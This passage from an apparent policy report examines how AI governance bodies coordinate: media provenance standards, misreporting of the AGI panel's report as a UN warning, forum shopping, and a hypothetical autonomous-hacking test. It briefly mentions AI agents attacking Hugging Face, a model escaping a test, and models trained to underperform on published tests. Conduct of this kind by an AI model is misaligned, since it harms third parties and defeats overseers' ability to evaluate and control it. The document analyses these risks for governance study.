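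Labels on AI-generated content have limits, partly because people can deceive others without AI. A newspaper could label every AI-generated image and still mislead readers by putting a false date on an old photograph. Suspicion of AI can also make it harder to verify authentic material, which is a serious problem for human rights groups that rely on video evidence.

Leibowicz discloses that she worked on both projects. This gave her access to people who might not have spoken openly to an outsider, but also an interest in the projects' reputation. She prioritized people who had joined both projects, and several people she approached declined because of employer restrictions. She did not interview ordinary readers or viewers, so the study shows what professionals believe about labels, not how audiences respond to them.

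### The authenticity standards collaboration

ITU, ISO and IEC lead a wider collaboration on standards for AI and multimedia authenticity. Its members include C2PA, the IETF, the committee behind the JPEG image format and the human rights group Witness, as well as companies and research institutes. Witness also took part in Partnership on AI's work.

In July 2025, the collaboration published a survey of technical standards and a paper to help governments write rules on synthetic media. The survey sorts existing standards into five groups: content provenance, trust and authenticity, identifiers for media files, declarations of rights, and watermarking. The survey should help publishers that do not know which standards exist, but it is less useful to a publisher whose photo agency, website software and social media platforms support different standards, because the collaboration cannot require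 any of them to change.

ITPro reported in December 2025 that ISO, IEC and ITU plan further work on deepfakes, misinformation and election interference. The three bodies acknowledged that most current deepfake detectors do not work well enough. A standard test could at least show which detectors fail on which kinds of video. Standards bodies are also well placed to make credentials from one company's camera readable in another company's browser, since both companies benefit.

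However, no standard would make platforms keep the metadata. Laws may do more. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires labels on some synthetic media, although someone spreading a fake anonymously is unlikely to obey it.

### How the AGI panel became "the UN"

News organisations can also mislead readers about AI with genuine material, as some did when they covered the AGI panel's report in 2025. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the report's nine authors took part "in their personal capacities". The former Assembly presidents who convened them could not speak for the UN either.

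NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, ran the headline "UN Sounds Alarm". The article first attributed the warning to the United Nations, then named the Council of Presidents without explaining that its members were former presidents. It never mentioned the nine authors. An AI-generated summary on the same page also attributed the warning to the UN.

Other Indian outlets published similar stories. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* is almost the same article with some sentences reworded. Madhyamam's *AI nearing human-like intelligence* uses much of the same material. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025) credits NDTV and goes further, describing a joint alert and an appeal from the UN's "top leadership".

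| Outlet | Source of the warning in the headline | Source in the text | Expert authors named? | Accuracy of quotations from the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | UN | UN, then the Council | No | One is not in the report |
| Oneindia | UN | UN, then the Council | No | Same error as NDTV |
| Madhyamam | UN | UN, then the Council, then "the UN report" | No | Same error as NDTV |
| Radiance News | UN | "The UN's top leadership", then the Council | No | None of the full-sentence quotations is in the report |

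The quotation that NDTV got wrong is about AGI's benefits and its "unprecedented risks". It does not appear in the Dutch translation of the full report, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). Its first 25 words match a sentence in The Millennium Project's announcement of the report, so it probably came from a version of the announcement. The announcement's sentence ends by warning of "loss of control and existential threats to humanity", whereas NDTV's version ends with autonomous harmful actions and threats to global security. NDTV therefore made the warning sound more official than it was, but also slightly milder.

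Radiance News introduced more errors. It quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as warning that unregulated AGI could "permanently destroy humanity". NDTV had attributed those words to a DeepMind research paper. Radiance News also attributed a plea for "human-centered AI design" to the report, which contains no such plea.

The mistake about the UN was easy to make. The Council has "United Nations" in its name, and the announcement mentioned that official UN briefings were expected. Slovakia had also asked the UN to circulate another text from the former presidents, UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025), as a document of the General Assembly. Circulating a document does not mean that the Assembly endorses it, but a reporter in a hurry could miss the difference.

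A warning from the UN would suggest that governments had agreed on the danger, but they had not even agreed to hold the special session the panel wanted. NDTV could have used an accurate headline that was no longer than its own, such as "Experts urge the UN to act on AGI".

These four articles are not a fair sample of the world's press. All four outlets are Indian, and at least one relied on NDTV, so their errors are not fully independent. David Wood's blog, dw2, correctly explained what the Council was, listed the panel's members and quoted the report at length. In April 2026, Fair Observer also distinguished the AGI panel from the scientific panel the UN had created.

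But Wood helps to run the Millennium Project's UK group. The Millennium Project featured five articles about the report on its website, at least three of them by people who hold positions in the project, including its communications director. So the most accurate coverage came partly from people who wanted the report to succeed. None of the four Indian articles discussed how the panel had chosen its members or mentioned that its mandate included stressing urgency, though a reporter could have raised both points after spending an hour on the report's annex.

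### Company voices and public opinion

Company announcements have long strongly influenced AI coverage. In 2018, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources cited had ties to industry, almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from government.

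The study predates ChatGPT, so those percentages may no longer hold, but the reason for the pattern has, if anything, become stronger. Developers know the most about their unreleased models and decide when to announce them, while independent researchers may need weeks to check a claim. When GPT-6 Astra launched, for example, reporters could quote OpenAI's president the same day but had little independent evidence beyond ARC Prize's results.

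Critics have also objected that coverage of extreme risks might make people care less about the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but not less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

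This weakens one part of the case against discussing AGI separately, because concern about one risk does not seem to reduce public concern about another. The AI Now Institute's worry about governments is different, since parliaments and UN meetings have limited time. The experiments also measured people's answers soon after they had read a few headlines, so they cannot show how years of coverage affect opinion or votes.

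### Whether journalists can help govern AI

Some members of the public expect news organisations to do more than report. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave people short stories about harm from generative AI in the media, set in the United States five years in the future, and asked who could prevent the harm and how. Participants named journalists, editors and publishers as well as governments and technology companies. After merging similar suggestions and removing unsuitable ones, the researchers had 228 proposals. The published averages imply that only about 40 people supplied the ideas, and news organisations were an obvious answer because the stories concerned the media.

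There is a good case for giving news organisations a seat on governance bodies, because their staff verify pictures every day and impostors already make fake videos under their brands. If they had stayed out of the work on provenance, camera makers and software companies would have written the standard without knowing how a newsroom edits a photograph or protects a source. For example, a record of when and where a picture was taken can prove that it is genuine, but it can also lead the police to the person who took it.

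The opposing view is that a news organisation cannot credibly investigate a body it helps to run. Its reporters might hesitate to expose a failure in a standard their employer had promoted, and readers might suspect them of holding back even if they did not. Members may also receive confidential information. A journalist who learned on a safety committee that a model had escaped a test would have to break a promise of confidentiality or keep a major story from the public.

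Working with an AI company on synthetic media does not necessarily make a publisher reluctant to confront it. The New York Times and OpenAI both took part in Partnership on AI's synthetic media work, yet the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. But a publisher's management decides whether to sue, so the lawsuit is little evidence of its reporters' independence. Payments from AI companies may threaten that independence more than joint work does, and several publishers, including News Corp and the Financial Times, have sold OpenAI access to their articles.

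The risk of joining a body depends largely on what it does. A publisher can send an engineer to C2PA with little risk, because the group's standard is public and reporters can criticise it freely. It should be far more reluctant to join a body that audits AI companies or decides whether a model is safe to release, since reporters need to be able to investigate those decisions. A publisher that does join a body can keep its representatives out of editorial decisions and disclose the connection in every relevant article. For example, when the news site Rappler covers the UN's scientific panel, it would need to tell readers that its co-founder Maria Ressa co-chairs the panel in a personal capacity.

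## Why coordination among these bodies is hard

Of the nine attempts, only the European code of practice is backed by a public authority that can fine a frontier developer under a law on AI. The table compares all nine.

| Case | Who took part | Who decided | What they issued | How long it took | Who enforces it | Was AGI addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World congress (ICGAI) | Academics, officials, consultants, civil society | The organisers | Talks at two online sessions; no guidelines | 2018 to 2021 | Nobody | No |
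| AGI panel | Nine experts convened by former General Assembly presidents | The nine experts | A report with proposals for the UN | From 2024 to April 2025 | Nobody | Yes, it was the whole subject |
| UN scientific panel and Dialogue | 40 panel members; 163 government delegations, companies and others at the Dialogue | The panel, for its report; two co-chairs, for the Dialogue's summary | A preliminary report; a summary | Almost two years from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue | Nobody | Barely |
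| International standards | Experts from companies, governments and universities | National standards bodies at ISO and IEC; ITU's members at ITU | Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Up to three years for a typical ISO standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Only indirectly |
| Professional societies | Members and other volunteers | Each society | Codes of ethics, IEEE 7000, policy advice | Five years from the start of IEEE's initiative to IEEE 7000 | The societies, against their own members | In IEEE's early drafts and an IFIP session |
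| Company commitments | Company leaders and governments | Each signatory | Seoul commitments, White House accord, Paris Call | Five months from the G7 summit to the Paris Call | Mostly nobody | No duty begins at AGI |
| European code | About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society | 13 independent experts, then the Commission and member states | A code with three chapters | Ten months from the first meeting | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Not by name, but the code covers loss of control |
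| Curricula | Educators, with surveys of employers | Three computing societies; UNESCO; the Commission and OECD | CS2023; frameworks for schools | About three years for CS2023 | Nobody | No |
| Media standards | News organisations, technology companies, civil society | The members of each coalition | C2PA's standard; Partnership on AI's framework | Since 2020, and still developing | Nobody, though EU law requires some labels | No |

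The durations are only roughly comparable, because some are counted from a first proposal and others from a first meeting. Some people were also involved in more than one case. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, sat on the AGI panel, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and helped to write the European code. Nine connected cases cannot prove why coordination fails, but comparing an explanation with them can show where it does not fit.

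### No shared definition of AGI

The lack of a definition of AGI hurts the AGI panel's proposals most, because certificates and treaty duties for AGI both require a way to tell which systems count as AGI. The other cases are much weaker evidence that the missing definition makes coordination hard. ICGAI produced no committee even though nobody there argued about AGI, and the European drafters dealt with loss of control by describing the danger instead of defining the kind of system that might cause it.

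Adding numbers to a definition can create a new problem if they conflict with thresholds used elsewhere. In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a proposal written for the Future of Life Institute, Christoph (2024) adds two technical thresholds to a conventional definition of AGI. One is computing power of more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. The other is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is more than 100 times higher than the second, so an agency using Christoph's figures could restrict models that the EU does not presume to pose such risks.

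A treaty might not need to define AGI exactly. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, law professors Martin and Kelly propose binding rules on the conditions in which developers train frontier models, including any that might turn out to be AGI. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 member states although much of the research it covers also has peaceful uses. States can evidently agree on a treaty before settling exactly what it covers. But the convention has weak enforcement, so it gives less reason to expect that states would comply.

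### Unequal speed

International standards and curricula are the best evidence for this explanation. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete may double several times during a typical ISO project, and the CS2023 computer science curriculum will be years old before the first students taught under it graduate.

Negotiations also tend to slow as more governments join. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp give an example from trade. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 per cent.

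However, some of the bodies that wrote fastest have had the least effect. The UN's scientific panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half, and the AGI panel was also quick, but neither report obliges anyone to act. The European code has had more effect, but the ten months it took don't include the time spent on the law behind it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers took three years to adopt it.

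Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The UN followed the Second World War, for example, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The events of 2026 support a weaker version of this claim. Within five months of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, company leaders had signed two joint texts and Barbados had hosted a summit on AI safety, but nothing they agreed was binding. The incidents made governments and companies meet sooner, but they were far smaller than the disasters in Chesterman's examples.

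### Rewards for going ahead alone

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, as in the two-company example. This explains why the company commitments contain no joint pause and why Anthropic weakened its own pledge.

It also explains why some of the other cases went better. Camera makers and members of the Frontier Model Forum gain when others join, and a university loses nothing if another teaches the same material, so none of them needed an enforcer.

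ICGAI, the proposed coordinating committee, was never formed because it needed money and a sponsor, and neither governments nor companies had enough to gain from providing them. It does not fit the pattern, since nobody stood to gain a lead by staying out.

Governments could change developers' incentives. Chesterman points out that governments control markets and essential supplies, and that American export controls have restricted access to advanced chips. But a government can lose interest. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce them. Governments have also asked less of companies than of themselves. In the Global Digital Compact, they committed to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

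### Rivalry between states

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from the UN, where governments divided over the Russian draft and the United States rejected global regulation. Chatham House goes further, arguing that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions of global AI governance "to a standstill". That is too strong for discussions as a whole, since 163 delegations went to Geneva. It is more convincing for enforceable agreements, which Chatham House considers politically untenable for both countries at present.

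Rivalry between the United States and China doesn't seem to be a general explanation for why coordination is hard. American and Chinese experts have worked on the same ISO and IEC standards committee since 2018, under voting rules that give neither country a veto. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two governments also supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI. They have cooperated when an agreement left each free to develop AI as it liked.

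Other countries may have less reason to compete. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) finds that regional forums representing 62 per cent of the world's economy have taken a practical, flexible approach to AI safety. This is evidence about how those forums work, but it does not show that they can influence the few companies trying to build AGI.

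Allies disagree too. The United States opposed the European code, and neither Britain nor France signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. Ending the rivalry with China would not settle those disputes.

### Doubtful legitimacy and unequal means to attend

In 2024, the UN estimated that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, who cites the estimate, discloses that he was the principal researcher for the UN body that made it.

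The UN Dialogue let many more countries attend, but attending did not necessarily give them influence. The day after it ended, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Participants in one session called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide between countries.

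Companies' influence on the European code and on standards committees raises similar concerns, but the drafters still produced their texts. Participation in the White House accord was even narrower, with six company leaders signing it. Universities around the world use CS2023, although a group based in the United States wrote its AI chapter.

Legitimacy matters more when a text needs outsiders' acceptance. The United States cited the selection process as one reason for voting against the UN panel's members. Governments that had no part in the White House accord have no obvious reason to treat its audits as proof of safety.

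Opening a forum to companies and civil society does not necessarily give them a say in its decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still decide the agenda, negotiate the text and control how it is carried out. Chesterman places power with the companies that decide what to build and when to release it. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different decisions. An activist could attend a UN meeting but be absent when diplomats settle the wording and when a company approves its next model.

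### Overlap and the choice of forum

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), and argued that such sets contain many legal inconsistencies because negotiators in one institution rarely coordinate their rules closely with those of another. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) similarly describes AI governance as a collection of new and partly overlapping arrangements.

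Without a hierarchy, a government or company can choose the forum most likely to give it what it wants. Cihon, Maas and Kemp list four ways of doing so: moving an issue to another organisation, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and making several compete. For example, rich countries resisted attempts by the UN's trade and development body to address intellectual property. They overruled developing countries and pushed the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, so the freedom to choose a forum mainly helps the already powerful. It can also help campaigners. When talks on landmines stalled under a UN arms convention, supporters of a ban went elsewhere and obtained the Ottawa Treaty.

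The harm from forum shopping depends partly on whether the institutions do the same job. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, argues that when institutions are substitutes for one another, forum shopping generally reduces how much states change their policies. This is worrying for AI because a 2025 inventory of more than a hundred AI institutions found only a weak division of labour among them, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*.

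China's new organisation, WAICO, fits the third method on the list. Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 institutions and texts on their priorities and membership rules. The priorities score was the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus the emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined a high score with membership open to any state. The researchers interpret this as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones.

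The scores warrant some caution. Three themes can raise the total and only two can lower it, so the scale runs from −2 to +3. The researchers scored the AI Act on its legal text but WAICO on its founding promises, before any country had signed. WAICO received full marks for open membership, yet none of the 29 countries that joined in July was Western.

Companies also choose between forums. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but refused the European code. A preference for weaker rules doesn't fully explain these choices, since Google signed the European code but was not among the first signatories of the much softer Paris Call. Legislation can limit forum shopping, as the AI Act still applies to Meta even though it rejected the code.

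*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the theory applies to commercial AI, which overlapping institutions govern, but not to strategic AGI development, which takes place in opposing blocs such as NATO and China's military programmes. The nine cases all mainly concern civilian AI, so this limit is fair. But commercial and strategic AI are hard to separate, because armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of Defense over military uses of Claude.

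### Centralised or distributed governance

If overlap causes some of these problems, a single institution might solve them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined this idea in 2020 using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and identified six considerations.

| Consideration | Historical example | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO | Centralised |
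| Cost and participation | Hundreds of environmental agreements require separate meetings, staff and reports | Centralised |
| Slowness and rigidity | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Distributed |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Distributed |
| Forum shopping | States can move an issue to a more effective forum or to a powerless one | Either |
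| Coordination of policies | Several trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades | Either |

The best argument for a central body is that it would have authority to resolve conflicts between rules. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting substances. These gases contribute strongly to global warming, so the protocol was undermining the aims of other environmental treaties. Governments took decades to amend it. AI standards could conflict in the same way.

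Cihon, Maas and Kemp nevertheless thought that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better attempts. They recommended monitoring whether existing institutions contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. They also warned that the real problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would just add another layer.

Later writers have mostly assumed that AI governance will remain distributed. Klein and Patrick (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) expected a regime complex and argued that managing its divisions would be essential. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they envisaged different states joining different initiatives, with non-binding agreements coming first.

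Kerry and colleagues are more enthusiastic about a distributed system, which they compare to the internet, where data can take another route if one part of the network fails. Their main example is the G7, which took up AI in 2016. It passed the work to the OECD, and the G20 later drew on the OECD's principles. In 2023 the G7 also adopted the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for advanced AI, and 49 governments outside the group joined a network supporting it.

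The comparison is imperfect because data arrives unchanged whichever route it takes, while a rule negotiated in the G7 may be very different from one negotiated at the UN, so one forum cannot simply replace another. Support within a forum can also fade. G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the final texts of their 2026 summit, Tanner and colleagues report, even though officials had updated its reporting system a month earlier. Both articles come from the Brookings Institution, which discloses general donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies could reasonably prefer a system without a central regulator, though the donations do not make the argument wrong.

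Martin and Kelly agree that governing every use of AI through one treaty would be too complicated because it would affect so many interests. They want a central regime for AGI alone, with duties to report and accept verification. It could begin as a framework convention or as an agreement among the leading AI states. A body with a narrow subject has fewer interests to reconcile, which removes part of the case against centralisation. But participation remains a problem, and Martin and Kelly themselves say that the risks cannot be managed without the United States.

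Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, rejects the search for a single blueprint. Reviewing it, Chesterman objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining why those with power would do it. The 2020 paper had already acknowledged that powerful states might resist. Chesterman adds that a few companies now make many of the decisions that a governance system would need to control. This problem affects both a central agency and a network of forums, since neither can test an unreleased model if its developer refuses and no government intervenes.

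### One test under four designs

The choice of design matters when, for example, governments and developers want to agree on a test of whether an AI agent can break into a company's network without human help. They need to choose realistic targets, set how much time and computing power the agent gets, and decide what result counts as dangerous. The table gives hypothetical paths to such a test, based on how each kind of body works.

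| Design | Who proposes the test | Who checks it | Who adopts it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | The agency's scientists | The agency's inspectors | Member states | States, by voting against it or staying out of the treaty |
| Coordinating committee | Any participant | Evaluators who volunteer | Each developer, buyer or insurer that wants to use it | Nobody, but anyone can ignore it |
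| Standards bodies | A national body or a committee | Experts, then national bodies | National bodies, by a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members | More than a quarter of all votes, but no single country |
| Small club of states and developers | Any member | Government institutes and developers | The members, by agreement | Any member the others cannot do without |

A UN agency could give the test the most legal force. Christoph's proposed organisation would have an assembly of states, an executive council, a scientific board and a commission on ethics and fairness. The scientific board could design the hacking test, inspectors could try it on several models, the assembly could approve it, and the council would enforce the result. This would go much further than the AGI panel, which asked only for a study of an agency. But Christoph expects the organisation to take five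 to seven years to be fully operational. By then, the original targets would probably be far too easy, so the treaty would have to let the scientists replace them without another vote.

A **coordinating committee** could begin much sooner because it needs no treaty. If the British and American testing institutes got different results for the same model, the committee could invite both to compare their methods and publish what they learned. It would be a good place to settle technical disagreements. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants wanted continuous testing because models change after release. But the committee could not make anyone use the agreed method, so a developer whose model did badly could choose a different test and advertise that result.

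Standards bodies could give the test more authority without letting one country stop it. Writing a standard would take between nine months and about three years, and a law could then require developers to follow it. But the method would be public, and a developer could train a model to do well or badly on published tasks. The standard would therefore have to describe how to build and run the test, while evaluators kept the targets secret. Governments would still have to decide which results were too dangerous.

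A **small club** of governments would have the easiest access to the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The voluntary system that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would also give the government up to 30 days' access before a model's release. But Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and that how it connects with the centre's work is unclear. The US government seems not to have settled who tests what, and the club's members would have to agree on that before they could share results.

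The club would also have to decide whether to invite China. The members could probably agree more quickly without China, but they might then have no access to unreleased Chinese models. If China joined, they would have to discuss hacking methods with a rival that could use them. Martin and Kelly point out that the Montreal Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which restricted nuclear tests, both began with a small group of leading states. But a hacking test is harder to share than a limit on ozone-depleting chemicals, because a detailed result may reveal an exploitable weakness.

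Under any of these designs, a developer could prevent the test by withholding its model, unless a law required access. The European Commission can already demand access, although lawyers dispute whether this power covers models still in testing. The Commission could therefore use a test from any of the other bodies without waiting for a UN agency.

The designs can also be combined. Government institutes in a club could develop the test, and a standards body could publish the method after others had tried it. A coordinating committee could track which developers used it, and national laws could set the limit and the penalty. This would be faster than creating an agency first and would give more countries a say than a club alone. It would still miss a model that a developer used only internally in a country that required no test.
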